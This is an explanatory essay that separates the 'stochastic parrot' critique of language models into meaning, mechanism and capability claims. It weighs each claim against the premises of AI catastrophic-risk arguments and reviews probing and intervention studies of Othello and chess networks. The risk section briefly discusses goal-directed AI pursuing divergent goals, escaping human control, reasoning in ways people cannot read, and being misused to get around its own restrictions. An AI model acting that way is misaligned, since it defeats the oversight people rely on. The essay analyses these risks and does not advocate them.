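# Refuting the stochastic-parrot view of language models and what it implies for AI risk

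## What the stochastic-parrot claim says and what the risk argument needs

Large language models are neural networks that produce text, and chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on them. The best-known dismissive name for them, "stochastic parrot", comes from *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (2021), by the linguist Emily Bender, the AI ethics researcher Timnit Gebru, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell. They wrote that a language model strings words together by probability ("stochastic" means governed by chance), without reference to what the words mean. Some people have since taken the phrase as a reason not to worry about where the technology is heading. Others reply that experiments have refuted it, and a few conclude from this that the public should take the risk of an AI catastrophe more seriously. Whether that conclusion follows depends on what the phrase means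 and on which premises the argument for catastrophe depends on.

### Next-token prediction

Developers build a language model by training it to predict text. Software first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each position, the network takes in the tokens so far and outputs a probability for every possible next token. Training then adjusts the network's parameters, the numbers that determine what it computes, to lower the cross-entropy loss. This loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the network gave to the token that actually came next, averaged over the training text. For example, if the text is "The capital of France is Paris" and the network gave "Paris" a probability of 0.25, the loss at that position is −ln 0.25, or about 1.39. At a probability of 0.9, it is about 0.11. To generate new text, the system uses these probabilities to pick a token,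 adds it to the text and repeats the process.

That account accurately describes the first stage of training but leaves out what happens afterwards. Lin (2026) points out in *Six misconceptions about large language models* that developers then fine-tune the same parameters on sample instructions and answers, and on rewards derived from human preferences. They also place the model inside a product that can treat its output as a command, run the command and feed the result back in as new text. A predicted token can then be part of a database query, and next-token prediction becomes a way of choosing actions. Tool access can improve performance substantially. GeneGPT, a language model connected to genomics databases, scored 0.83 on a genomics benchmark where models without tools scored between 0.00 and 0.44. Lin concludes that anyone making a claim about capability or risk should specify the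 deployed system, because neither can be determined from the training objective alone.

### What the 2021 paper argued

Bender and colleagues define a language model as a system for "haphazardly stitching together sequences of linguistic forms" from its training data, using probabilistic information about how those forms combine. The term "stochastic parrot" draws on the verb "to parrot", which means to repeat without understanding.

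Older language models predicted each word from the few before it, usually five or fewer, and could capture only local patterns. Newer ones stay on topic for paragraphs. Bender and colleagues wanted to explain why this output seems so coherent, and they attributed it to the reader. People interpret language by forming a picture of whoever produced it, including that person's beliefs and intentions, and they do this from habit even when there is no such person.

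"On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots: Can Language Models Be Too Big?" is mostly about the problems that come with size. Bender and colleagues cite an estimate that training one model, including an automated search for its design, emitted 284 tonnes of carbon dioxide, against about 5 tonnes a year for an average person. They argue that text from the web over-represents dominant views, so that models reproduce slurs and stereotypes, and that nobody can properly document datasets of this size. They describe a study in which GPT-3, then among the largest models, wrote in the persona of a conspiracy theorist, and they warn that extremists could use such text to fill recruitment boards. They cite the case of a Palestinian man whom Israeli police arrested after translation software turned his "good morning" into "attack them". They also warn that attackers can extract personal information from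 a model's training data.

None of these harms requires a model to understand anything, so proof that language models understand every word they produce would barely change the concerns about carbon emissions, stereotypes and the wrongful arrest. Several of the harms are worse because the model doesn't understand, since readers attribute a meaning and an author to text for which no one is accountable. The harms listed in the paper's conclusion don't include loss of control over AI or human extinction. The phrase later became a source of comfort, although it was coined in a warning.

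According to Lin, the phrase began as shorthand for a broad critique of scale, data and synthetic text, and became a "folk theory", an informal account of what these systems are and could ever become. The forum post *Hunting Undead Stochastic Parrots* similarly argues that the critique is refuted on some readings and still valid on others because nobody defined it clearly. The post also reports that Mitchell herself has since written that "AI systems", as distinct from language models, do not count as stochastic parrots.

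### Three claims in one phrase

The phrase "stochastic parrot" combines at least three claims. The meaning claim is that models do not mean or understand anything by their words. Bender and colleagues base this claim on a theoretical argument from 2020, in which Bender and Alexander Koller reasoned that languages pair forms with meanings, but the training data contain only the forms. Bender and Koller illustrated the argument with an octopus eavesdropping on an underwater cable.

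The mechanism claim is that language models compute only with surface statistics, meaning regularities in which tokens follow or accompany which, and have no internal model of what the text is about. Bender and colleagues come close to this when they write that generated text is not grounded in "any model of the world". They infer this from the training data, which never included sharing thoughts with a listener, and researchers can check the inference by examining the network. *Hunting Undead Stochastic Parrots* treats this reading as one of several, whereas *LLMs are not stochastic parrots* (2026) isolates it as the "strong stochastic parrot hypothesis", which is the view that token co-occurrence, surface syntax and similar patterns ultimately explain everything a model does. The preprint presents this as a claim that people often take the phrase "stochastic parrot" to imply, whatever its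 inventors intended.

The capability claim is that models cannot do certain things, such as solve new problems or plan. In the 2021 paper, Bender and colleagues say that language models succeed only in tasks "that can be approached by manipulating linguistic form", and they cite experiments in which researchers removed accidental cues from test questions and showed how much the models had relied on them. But they never say which tasks models cannot do, and they allow that a large enough model might "cheat its way through" tests of understanding. The firm prediction that no language model will ever do some particular thing comes mostly from later readers. One can also reject the capability claim without making very strong claims about what models can do. *Neither Stochastic Parroting nor AGI* (2025), a position paper, does this and cites the ability to pick up a task from examples in the prompt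 as evidence against parroting.

A person can accept one of the three claims and reject another, as the philosopher Hendrik Kempt and the computer scientist Alon Lavie do in *Simulated Reasoning is Reasoning!* (2026). The paper is about reasoning models, which developers train to write out intermediate steps before answering. Kempt and Lavie accept the meaning claim, since they deny that these models understand or know anything in the philosophically demanding sense. They reject the capability claim, because a model that imitates the steps of a person thinking aloud can test those steps, correct some of its errors and arrive at information it did not start with. They count this as reasoning, even if it remains brittle and prone to failures of common sense. They are undecided about whether the written steps reflect something like symbol manipulation underneath, which is the question of mechanism,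 but see limited reason so far to think so. Their position is consistent, and an experiment that refuted the mechanism claim would not force them to change their minds about meaning.

### From parrots to risk

Louis Rosenberg makes the most direct argument from "not a parrot" to "more dangerous" in an article for Big Think. Rosenberg is a technologist who has warned about superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) for a decade. Readers of one of his earlier pieces had insisted that current systems are only stochastic parrots. He replies that this description is outdated and gives the public "a false sense of security" about superintelligence.

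Rosenberg cites two experiments on what networks represent. In one, a network trained on the board game Othello contained an internal map of the board, which researchers could edit. Rosenberg describes this network as trained on language stating the rules, but the researchers trained it on sequences of moves. The result is more interesting for that, since the network had to infer the board. The other experiment found "space neurons" and "time neurons" in a language model that encode where places are and when events happened. Rosenberg gives the highest rating to behavioural evidence that models solve problems absent from their training data. As an example, he gave Google's Gemini 3 a puzzle about changing a tyre with a broken wrench, though he admits that he cannot guarantee the training data held nothing similar.

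Kempt and Lavie make a milder version of the argument. They think someone who knows little about language models and pictures them as parrots may underestimate what they can do, and so become more vulnerable to the risks of using them. They add that the image "might dampen the demand for regulation". This claim is about how a metaphor affects people, and it could be true even if the metaphor were accurate. Rosenberg also wants readers to revise their view of the technology itself.

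Neither work measures the effect on attitudes. Lin cites nationally representative studies which found that the public's metaphors for AI matter for trust and adoption, so some effect is plausible, though trusting a product is different from wanting it regulated. The 2021 paper is also a counterexample, because Bender and colleagues combined a low opinion of what models understand with a demand for restraint. They used the parrot image to urge the field to back away from ever larger models, and asked what policies could regulate the use of such models.

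### The premises of the risk argument

Catastrophic risk is the chance that AI causes harm on the scale of mass death or a lasting loss of human control. One way this could happen is through the AI system's own actions, and the argument for that risk has four premises.

1. Great capability: AI systems come to outperform people at the work on which power depends, such as scientific research, strategy, persuasion and breaking into computers.
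2. Goal-directedness: some of these systems choose actions because of the outcomes they lead to, and do so across varied circumstances.
3. Divergent goals: the outcomes these systems pursue differ from what people want, by enough to matter at that level of capability.
4. Failure of control: people do not notice, correct or stop the systems in time.

Rosenberg's closing paragraph contains the premises about capability and divergence. He expects AI to become much smarter and faster than individual humans, and he doubts that it will represent human interests, since knowing people extremely well is not the same as being a person. Kempt and Lavie discuss plans and control. They say that reasoning models can draw up plans that call for action in the real world, and that some of these models take shortcuts in their reasoning that humans cannot read. They recall the philosopher Nick Bostrom's example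 of an AI that is told to make paperclips and uses all available resources to do so, and they stress that such a system needs no malice or hidden agenda. They also say that today's models do not yet pose the control problem on the scale Bostrom had in mind.

Catastrophe by this route requires all four premises to be true. Its probability is the probability of great capability, multiplied by the probability of goal-directedness given that capability, and so on for the other two premises. Evidence for or against one premise can change the result only to the extent that the others are probable.

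Misuse is a second route, and it has fewer requirements because a person supplies the goal. The system doesn't need goals of its own, let alone goals that diverge from its user's. Misuse takes only a capable system, someone with a harmful purpose and the means to carry it out, and safeguards that fail. Kempt and Lavie point out that the reasoning ability that makes a model useful in research also serves malicious ends, including the search for ways around a model's own restrictions. The extremist recruiters in the 2021 paper are also an example of misuse, at a much smaller scale.

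The three parrot claims bear on these premises very unevenly.

| Premise | Meaning claim | Mechanism claim | Capability claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Great capability | No bearing | Indirect: a reason to expect limits | Contradicts it |
| Goal-directedness | No bearing on a functional definition | Partial: planning draws on a picture of the situation | Partial: denies the ability to plan |
| Divergent goals | No bearing | No bearing | No bearing |
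| Failure of control | No bearing | Indirect, in both directions | Indirect: a weak system is easier to stop |
| Misuse route | No bearing | Indirect, through capability | Contradicts the need for a capable system |

Most of the reassurance about AI risk comes from the capability claim. If language models could not solve new problems, the argument that they could cause a catastrophe would fail at its first premise, and the argument for large-scale misuse would fail too. The mechanism claim matters mainly as a reason to believe the capability claim, because a network that holds only surface statistics should break down where the statistics of its training data no longer apply. Refuting the mechanism claim removes that reason to expect limits, but does not by itself show how capable any system is. Direct measurements of capability may make the question of mechanism redundant for this purpose.

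A system can be goal-directed without communicative intent, the intention to convey something to somebody. A chess program has no such intention, but it still selects moves because they lead to winning positions. Bender and colleagues deny that a language model has communicative intent, but this doesn't rule out goal-directedness in the risk argument's sense, which concerns how a system picks its actions. A philosopher who thinks that machines don't mean anything by their output can still accept that they are goal-directed in this sense.

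Evidence against the mechanism claim could mean that AI systems are harder to control or easier. A system with a detailed model of its surroundings, including its supervisors, may be harder to contain. But if researchers can read and edit that model from outside, they have a means of oversight that surface statistics would not give them. Kempt and Lavie see a similar double effect in written reasoning, which a second model can check as the first produces it, as long as the steps stay legible.

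### World models, probes and interventions

Testing the mechanism claim requires saying what a parrot would lack. The usual answer is a world model, an internal representation of the state of the thing described or simulated, which the network uses to produce its output. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?* (Li, Viégas and Wattenberg, 2025) turns this into criteria that an experimenter can check.

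Their worked example is a network that Alec Radford and two colleagues trained in 2017 to predict the next character in Amazon reviews. Radford's group found a single neuron whose activation (the number it outputs for a given text) tracked whether the reviewer was pleased. In the notation of Li and colleagues, the world $W$ is the reviewers and their feelings, and an observation function $\alpha$, the writing and collecting of reviews, turns that world into text. The first part of the network, $f_1$, turns the text into activations, and a second part turns the activations into a prediction. The world model $M$ is the reviewer's sentiment. A function $\varphi_1$ leads to it straight from the world, by way of a human labeller's judgement, and a function $g$ reads it off the activations. The network contains the world model if the two routes agree, at least to a good approximation:

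$$\varphi_1 = g \circ f_1 \circ \alpha$$

Researchers call the function $g$ a probe. It is a small classifier or regression that they train to read some property from a network's activations. The probe has to be simple, because a complicated one might compute the answer itself, and its success would then be poor evidence about the network. It is usually linear, which means it uses only a weighted sum of the activations.

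Even a simple probe can succeed for uninteresting reasons, so Li and colleagues add two conditions to exclude them. One is that the world model be "learned", meaning that no equally simple function could read the same thing directly from the input. Counts of which words occur near each other already contain a rough linear picture of social relations and geography, so a network that takes in such data may merely pass that picture along. For this reason, Li and colleagues say that more work would be needed to show that the model of places and dates behind Rosenberg's "space neurons" is learned. One check is to run the same probe on a random function of the input. If the probe fails there but succeeds on the trained network, its success is probably due at least partly to training.

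The other condition is that the world model be "emergent", meaning that no simple function could compute it from the output either. If developers train a network to label reviews as positive or negative, finding a representation of sentiment inside it is unsurprising, because the task requires one. Together, the two conditions rule out representations that follow trivially from the data or the task.

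A representation may pass both tests and still have no effect on the network's output. Activations have so many dimensions that a linear probe can often pick out a fact about the world that the rest of the network does not use. Researchers therefore use interventions, in which they change the activations during a run and check whether the output changes as their hypothesis predicts. When Radford's group fixed the sentiment neuron at one value, the network wrote positive reviews, and when they fixed it at another, it wrote negative ones. This makes the world model causal in Li and colleagues' terms, though incomplete, because sentiment alone does not determine the next character.

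The criteria concern the inside of a network, so good performance alone does not meet them. A program could predict every position in tic-tac-toe from a lookup table of move sequences, and Li and colleagues see no point in saying that it has a model of the game. They also expect world models in general-purpose systems to be local, applying only to some kinds of input, and often mixed with cruder rules of thumb. Finding one world model therefore refutes the mechanism claim for one network on one subject, but doesn't show how much of the network's other behaviour still relies on surface statistics.

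Li and colleagues require only that a world model represent the current state of things, and they leave the effects of actions to future work. Planning in the usual sense also requires predicting what each action would cause and ranking the results, which their definition doesn't include. The review-writing network, for example, had a causal model of a customer's mood but no preference about whether the customer was happy. An explicit world model isn't strictly necessary for pursuing a goal either. "Model-free" reinforcement learning trains agents to earn rewards without giving them one, although some of these agents seem to develop internal maps anyway.

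## Experiments on models trained on Othello and chess moves

Board games are a good test of the mechanism claim because a list of moves fully determines the position on the board without including it. If a network trained only to predict moves from such lists represents the position, it has learned something that isn't in the text. The best-known experiment of this kind used Othello, and the machine-learning researcher Andrew Ng, among others, has cited it in the debate over understanding. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small language model on lists of Othello moves and then searched its activations for the board position.

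### Training Othello-GPT

Othello is a two-player game on an 8×8 board. It starts with two black and two white discs in the centre, and black moves first. Each new disc must trap one or more of the opponent's discs in a horizontal, vertical or diagonal line between itself and another disc of the player's colour. The trapped discs then change colour. The game ends when neither player can move, and the player with more discs wins. A disc can change colour many times in a game, often because of a move several squares away, so it is hard to keep track of the board from a list of moves alone.

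The network, Othello-GPT, is a transformer, the type of network behind today's chatbots, with eight layers and about 25 million parameters. It holds a vector of 512 numbers for every move so far, and each layer adds to these vectors, partly using the vectors of earlier moves. Its vocabulary has 60 tokens, one for each square on which a player can place a disc (the four central squares are occupied from the start). Li and colleagues gave every token a random starting vector, treated each game as a sentence and trained the network to predict the next token. Nothing in the set-up indicated which squares were neighbours, that there were two players or that discs change colour.

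Li and colleagues used two sets of Othello games. The championship set came from two websites and held about 140,000 games between human players, who were presumably trying to win. The synthetic set held 20 million training games in which a program made random legal moves. To test the networks, they fed them the beginnings of games the networks had not seen and checked whether the move given the highest probability was legal. An untrained network chose an illegal move 93.29% of the time, compared with 5.17% after training on the championship games and 0.01% after training on the synthetic games.

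Memory could in principle explain these figures. Li and colleagues therefore built another training set without any game that opens with C5, one of the four possible first moves, which removes a quarter of the tree of possible games. A network trained on this set still chose an illegal move only 0.02% of the time, on sequences it could not have memorised. The test does not completely rule out memory, since games with different openings can reach the same position, but the network receives only moves, never positions. The test also doesn't show how the network chooses legal moves. An elaborate set of statistics about which moves tend to accompany which might conceivably do as well, and the network's choice of moves can't show whether it relies on such statistics.

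### Reading the board from the activations

Li and colleagues trained probes to say, for each of the 64 squares, whether it was empty, black or white at a given point in the game. Always answering "empty" would be wrong about half the time. They tried linear probes and also nonlinear ones, which were small networks with one hidden layer. As a control, they trained the same probes on an untrained Othello-GPT. The lowest error rates they got from any layer were:

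| Network | Linear probe | Nonlinear probe |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 26.7% | 25.4% |
| Championship games | 23.6% | 9.4% |
| Synthetic games | 20.4% | 1.7% |

The untrained network does better than the constant guess because even random parameters preserve some information about which moves occurred. Comparing against it matters most for the nonlinear probe, which could be working out the board from the moves by itself. If so, the probe should also succeed on the untrained network, where the moves are still partly recoverable, but it gets a quarter of the squares wrong there.

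The failure of the linear probes was odd, though. It suggested that the network stored the board in some complicated form, and it left some room to suspect that the nonlinear probe was computing part of the board state itself.

### Flipping one disc

To find out whether Othello-GPT uses its board, Li and colleagues changed the board inside the network while leaving the list of moves alone. Call the network's activations at the latest move $x$, the probe $p_\theta$ and the desired board $B'$, which differs from the real board $B$ in a single square. The edit is

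$$x' \leftarrow x - \alpha \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}_{CE}(p_\theta(x), B')}{\partial x}$$

where $\mathcal{L}_{CE}$ is the cross-entropy between the probe's reading and the desired board, and $\alpha$ is the size of the step. This is the ordinary procedure for training a probe, turned round: instead of adjusting the probe to fit the activations, it adjusts the activations until the probe reads $B'$.

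An edit in one layer was not enough. In one example, the next layer changed the disc back to its original colour, presumably because it could still use the unedited vectors from earlier moves. Li and colleagues therefore repeated the edit in every layer from the fourth to the last, and after a few layers the disc stayed as they had set it.

The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) uses a 4×4 board to illustrate the experiment, and a board of that size is enough to show what the edit should do. Black has opened at a2, which trapped the white disc on b2 and turned it black. It is now white's turn.

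```
  Real board           Edited board

    a b c d              a b c d
1   . . . .          1   . . . .
2   B B B .          2   B W B .
3   . B W .          3   . B W .
4   . . . .          4   . . . .
```

On the real board, white has one disc, on c3, and three legal moves: a1, which traps b2 along the diagonal, a3, which traps b3, and c1, which traps c2. If the experimenter edits the activations so that the probe reads b2 as white, a3 and c1 remain legal on the edited board, but a1 no longer traps anything. Two new moves also become legal, because d2 now traps c2 between two white discs and b4 traps b3 in the same way. If the network calculates legal moves from its internal board, the probability of a1 should fall sharply and those of b4 and d2 should rise. If it relies on statistics about the moves in the record, it should still predict a1, a3 and c1, because the record hasn't changed.

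The edited board could not occur in a real game. It has five discs, so black has made one move, but that move flipped no discs, which the rules forbid. Li and colleagues tested 1,000 cases with impossible boards like this one and 1,000 with edited boards that legal play can reach. For each case, they counted the legal moves on the edited board, took that many of the network's top-ranked moves, and added the number of illegal moves included to the number of legal moves left out. Without an edit, the network's predictions averaged 2.68 errors for the reachable boards and 2.59 for the impossible ones. With the edit, the averages fell to 0.12 and 0.06. Because the two lists are the same length, including an illegal move always means leaving out a legal one, so any case with an error has at least two. At most 6% of the reachable cases and 3% of the impossible ones therefore contained an error.

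The results on impossible boards are the experiment's strongest evidence, because the training data contain no statistics about what follows a position that cannot occur, yet the network's predictions still followed the rules of Othello. Li and colleagues also repeated the edit square by square to map which discs a given prediction depended on. In the network trained on random games, these were almost exactly the discs that made the move legal (in the example above, b2 and c3 for the move a1). In the network trained on championship games, many other squares also mattered, as one would expect if it had learned some strategy.

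The Othello results are strong evidence of a world model by criteria that three of the same researchers published in 2025. The representation of the board came from training, since probes fail on the untrained network, and the edits show that it affects the model's predicted moves. It also isn't a trivial by-product of the task, because a list of legal moves doesn't give the colour of every disc.

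### Mine and yours

*Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023) offered a simple explanation for why linear probes had recovered the board less accurately than nonlinear ones. Othello-GPT predicts the moves of both players, and the rules are the same for both, so the next move depends on which discs belong to the player whose turn it is, not which discs are black. When Nanda and colleagues trained linear probes to label each square as "mine", "yours" or "empty" from that player's point of view, accuracy rose to 99.6% in the best layer. On the same network, a linear probe for black, white and empty reached 75.0%, and a nonlinear one 98.7%.

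A linear probe for black and white fails because the network stores each disc's colour relative to the player whose turn it is. Let $c$ be +1 for a black disc and −1 for a white one, and let $t$ be +1 when it is black's turn and −1 when it is white's. The network stores $m = c \cdot t$, which is +1 for "mine" and −1 for "yours". Recovering the colour requires computing $m \cdot t$, which a linear probe cannot do because a weighted sum cannot multiply two of its inputs. For a black disc that stays where it is, the stored value switches sign with every move, so a linear probe for "black" gets as many positive values as negative ones. The score of 75% fits this explanation. On average over a game, about half the squares are empty, so a probe that classified every empty square correctly and assigned colours to the rest at random would get roughly three-quarters right.

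Because the representation is linear, it is much easier to edit. Nanda and colleagues added a multiple of one of the probe's directions to the activations, using the "mine" direction to flip a disc and the "empty" direction to remove one. Flipping a disc this way left 0.10 errors per case, compared with 2.72 without an edit, and about the same as the more elaborate 2022 procedure. Removing a disc left 0.02. *Agentic Large Language Models* raises the concern that the probe in the original study, rather than the network, computed the board. A linear probe gives much less reason to suspect this.

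Accuracy on its own can still flatter a probe. Many squares are easy to get right, since a disc that nobody has turned still belongs to whoever played it. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, proposes to read every probe score against a floor, which is what simple features of the input already predict, and a ceiling, which is what the complete input could predict. For a probe score $R$ the useful quantity is then

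$$U = \frac{R - \text{floor}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{floor}}$$

Garg re-examined four well-known probing studies, including the work on Othello, by comparing their results with a baseline computed from the input text alone. Some of their claims held, but the input text largely accounted for others. The evidence from Othello-GPT doesn't depend on probe accuracy alone, because edits to its activations show that the network uses the information the probe detects.

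Nanda and colleagues also traced some of the computation. In the first layer, attention heads (the components that carry information from one position to another) pass on which squares have already been played, which raises a probe's accuracy at identifying empty squares from 76.8% before the heads to 98.9% after them. Some heads use only the moves of the player whose turn it is, and others use only the opponent's. The network also represents which discs the latest move flipped. According to *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025), follow-up work found a linear representation of the board even in transformers with one layer and one attention head, and this representation became clearer in deeper ones.

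From about the middle of the game onwards, Nanda and colleagues often found the correct legal moves in an earlier layer than the correct board. This doesn't fit the idea that the network works out the board first and then the legal moves. They suggest that the network has more than one way to find legal moves. Late in the game, most of the remaining empty squares are legal moves, so a shortcut that checks an empty square's surroundings may be enough. The board doesn't fully explain what the network does, but it still plays a part at that stage, since editing it in late positions reduced errors from 1.988 to 0.112.

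### A bag of heuristics

*OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics*, a 2024 forum post, looks more closely at how the network works out the board and the moves. The evidence it presents suggests that the network uses a large collection of rules of thumb, each covering a small part of the board, rather than a compact procedure like one a programmer would write.

The researchers traced one rule through the first two layers. If the latest move is on A4, and B4 and C4 are both occupied, the network shifts B4, C4 and D4 towards "theirs". This is often right, because a player who places a disc on A4 may well be trapping a line, but it is wrong when B4 or C4 belongs to the other player. The network then takes more layers to reach the correct state. The researchers saw the same pattern across many games, with the probability for a given square rising and falling from layer to layer as different rules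 pushed it in different directions.

They found something similar in the step from the board to the moves. Othello has 1,036 patterns of discs that can make a move legal. In the middle and later layers, individual neurons each respond to a small group of these patterns, all for the same target square. Neurons in layers 4 to 6 with an F1 score above 0.99 (a score of 1 means no misses and no false alarms) covered 75.2% of all patterns. Other neurons respond mainly to how many moves the players have made, which also helps the model predict legal moves because corner and edge squares are hardly ever legal early in the game.

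The rules in the post describe how Othello-GPT builds an internal model of the board, and a parrot in the sense of the mechanism claim would have no such model. The rules therefore don't support the parrot view, even though a bag of heuristics resembles a bag of statistics. The rule about A4 uses which squares are occupied to estimate who owns the discs, and ownership never appears in the list of moves. The second set of rules then takes the estimated board as its input. The post's plan for future work was to rebuild the network from such rules by hand, which would add evidence that it computes a board on the way to its predictions.

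Few human pictures of the world would count as world models if the term required a compact and exact algorithm, a stricter definition that a defender of the claim could adopt. The network's architecture also helps explain why it doesn't use the obvious algorithm. A person following a game updates the board after each move and starts from the updated board at the next. A commenter on the post explains that a transformer can't do this, because the finished board for move 10 exists only in a late layer, where the early layers processing move 11 can't access it. The network has to estimate the whole board afresh at each move, in a fixed number of steps. Many approximate rules working in parallel may be close to the best solution possible with eight layers.

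The post is an interim report, and the researchers could not rule out that the network also contains a compact algorithm. They point out that the network is very large for its task, with room for thousands of special cases, and that a smaller one might have had to learn a more general method. There is some evidence of structure above the level of single squares. The linear probes treat every combination of square and owner as a separate item, but *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions* (2026) reports that the directions have structure in common.

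The heuristics do support a weaker form of the capability claim. World models are appealing partly because they should work in unfamiliar situations, but a model built from rules that are usually right may fail when several of them are wrong at once. Othello-GPT occasionally predicts an illegal move, which a simple program would never do. Other researchers have used coherence metrics to look for such defects in models of Othello and of a street map. So the network has a world model, but this doesn't guarantee that it is reliable everywhere.

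### More models, and a harder game

The results above all come from one small architecture. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) used the same two sets of games to train seven language models, ranging from older ones such as GPT-2 and Bart to the more recent Mistral and Qwen2.5. After training on 2,000 synthetic games, the models' top choice was illegal between 34% and 77% of the time. After training on the full set, the rate was below 0.1% for every model. Versions pretrained on ordinary language often did worse than versions trained from scratch, so whatever the models learned about Othello didn't come from text.

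The paper's headline figure, "up to 99% accuracy", measures how well the activations of two models match after one set is mapped onto the other, not the share of squares that a probe gets right. Yuan and Søgaard distrust probes, which can pick up accidental correlations and don't show how a network arranges the squares relative to each other. Instead, they took the final activations of two models and learned a linear map from one set to the other, in one version without using information about which activations belonged to the same position. They then measured how closely the mapped vectors pointed in the same direction as the other model's vectors. The 99% comes from the best cases of the unsupervised version.

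The result is striking because very different networks seem to have ended up with nearly the same internal arrangement, and the board is the natural candidate for what they have in common. Yuan and Søgaard seem too generous, though, in considering it considerably stronger evidence than the earlier studies. Two networks that had learned the same statistics about moves might also agree, and the method involves no edits, so it can't show that the shared structure affects the output. The study's contribution is to show that the finding doesn't depend on one architecture.

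When the models were also asked for two moves in a row, errors rose to between 3% and 6% even with the full synthetic set, and to between 22% and 37% with the full championship set. An accurate representation of the current board evidently doesn't guarantee accuracy even two moves ahead.

Nanda and colleagues' methods worked on the Othello network trained on random games but gave poor results on the one trained on human championship games. This raised the possibility that clean world models form only from huge artificial datasets. Karvonen (2024), in *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, suspected instead that there had been too few human games. Chess is far more popular than Othello, so he could download 16 million games from the website Lichess, about 120 times as many as in the human Othello dataset.

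He trained two networks, with 8 and 16 layers, to predict the next character in chess games written in standard notation ("1.e4 e5 2.Nf3" and so on), so they had to learn the notation as well as the game. The larger network made legal moves 99.8% of the time and won 64% of its games against the chess program Stockfish at its lowest level, which corresponds to a chess rating of about 1300 Elo. In a sample of 100 games, every one had diverged from the games in the training data by the tenth turn, so the network wasn't just repeating memorized games.

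Chess has more kinds of piece than Othello, so Karvonen's linear probes had to distinguish 13 possibilities for each square. They were right for 99.6% of squares, compared with about 75% on untrained networks. To intervene, he picked a piece the network was about to move and subtracted that piece's direction from the activations. If the network uses its internal board, it should then choose moves that are legal without the piece. Before the edit, only about 41% of its moves were legal on the changed board, mostly because it kept moving the piece that was supposed to be gone. The edit raised this to 92%, though it was a bit crude, since it also blurred the network's representation of neighbouring pieces.

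Karvonen also found that the chess model represents the players' skill, which has no counterpart in the random Othello games. Estimating skill helps predict a human game because the moves depend partly on how good the players are. The training text didn't include the players' ratings, but a linear probe could distinguish players rated below 1550 from those rated above 2050 with 90.5% accuracy, compared with 69.3% on an untrained network.

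He then raised and lowered this estimate by adding or subtracting a "skill vector" during play. The vector was the difference between the average activations over 2,000 games between strong players and those over 2,000 games between weak ones. The 16-layer network's win rates against Stockfish were as follows.

| Starting position | No change | Skill vector added | Skill vector subtracted |
|---|---|---|---|
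| Standard | 69.6% | 72.3% | 11.9% |
| After 20 random moves | 16.7% | 43.2% | 5.9% |

In the second row, adding the vector multiplied the win rate by 2.6. Karvonen's explanation is that 20 random moves look like beginners' play, and a network trained to predict what comes next will continue the game as beginners would. His skill probe classified 99.4% of these games as low in skill, which supports this. The network could play better than it did, but its estimate of the players' skill lowered the quality of its moves. This makes it harder to infer a language model's limits from poor performance, which can partly reflect the kind of text the model was continuing.

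Karvonen's result shows that training on human games is not an obstacle in itself. It doesn't prove that dataset size was the problem in Othello, because the experiments differed in both the game and the number of records.

### Looking ahead in Leela

Othello-GPT and Karvonen's networks represent the current board. Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, studied whether a network also represents what will happen later in the game. They used Leela Chess Zero, then the strongest chess engine based on a neural network. Leela normally combines its network with an explicit search through possible continuations. Jenner and colleagues switched the search off and examined the network alone, which processes a position once and outputs a probability for each move. Even without search, the network has a rating above 2600 on Lichess.

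A network could play that well by recognizing patterns that tend to be good, such as a knight attacking two pieces at once. To find positions where patterns are not enough, Jenner and colleagues started from 900,000 chess puzzles and kept the about 22,500 that Leela solved and a weaker network failed. In one, white gives up a knight on g6, black's only reply is to capture it with a pawn, and white checkmates by moving a rook to h4. The knight move only makes sense because of the rook move, which Jenner and colleagues count as the third move.

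The first experiment used activation patching. The researchers altered each puzzle slightly so that the best move changed, ran the network on the altered position, and copied the activations for one square from that run into the run on the original puzzle. Leela handles each square much as a language model handles a token, so activations belong to particular squares. If the network uses information stored in the activations on h4, overwriting them should make it less likely to choose the correct move. Overwriting the square where the third move lands lowered the log odds of the correct first move by 1.88 on average in layer 10, enough to reduce a probability of 50% to 13%. The average reduction was 0.55 for the most influential of the other squares, excluding the altered square and the destination of the first move.

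Jenner and colleagues also found an attention head that carries information from the square of the third move back to the square of the first. Removing this one connection, out of roughly 1.5 million of its kind, lowered the log odds of the correct move by more than 1.5 in over 10% of puzzles. Other heads follow the way a knight, bishop or rook moves, and seem to compute what a piece would do after it arrives. Blocking the relevant ones lowered the log odds of the correct move by at least 1.5 in 60% of puzzles. A simple probe predicted the third move with 92% accuracy before the first had been played, compared with 15% on an untrained copy of Leela.

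Jenner and colleagues call the Othello and chess work on board tracking "orthogonal" to their own work on look-ahead in Leela. Othello-GPT is not shown the board and has to infer it. Leela gets the current board as its input, so finding that board inside it would be trivial. Future moves are not in the input, and deriving them from the position requires calculating what each player would do. Only the look-ahead finding bears much on planning, and so on the premise of goal-directedness. The synthetic Othello-GPT shows that a model can learn an excellent representation of the board from games in which nobody was trying to win.

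Jenner and colleagues' results don't establish that Leela plans in the full sense. Planning involves comparing alternatives, and they looked for only a single line of play, in hard puzzles that Leela had solved. Puzzles that begin with a sacrifice are heavily over-represented in that set, and the effects are weaker in the rest. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (2025) partly fills the gap. It reports look-ahead of up to seven moves and signs that the network processes several lines, though the extent of both varies greatly with the position. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) repeats the look-ahead analyses on puzzles whose solution emerges in the middle of the network but is lost by the end. It concludes that learned priors can override look-ahead that is working normally, which means a network may have the machinery for planning and still not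 act on the result.

Leela also learned from different data than a language model does. Its training examples came from an earlier version's search, a process that looks ahead. The experiment shows that a transformer can learn to compress some of that search into a single pass. It doesn't show that predicting ordinary text has the same effect, and Jenner and colleagues say their results allow no immediate conclusions about large language models.

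### From board games to open text

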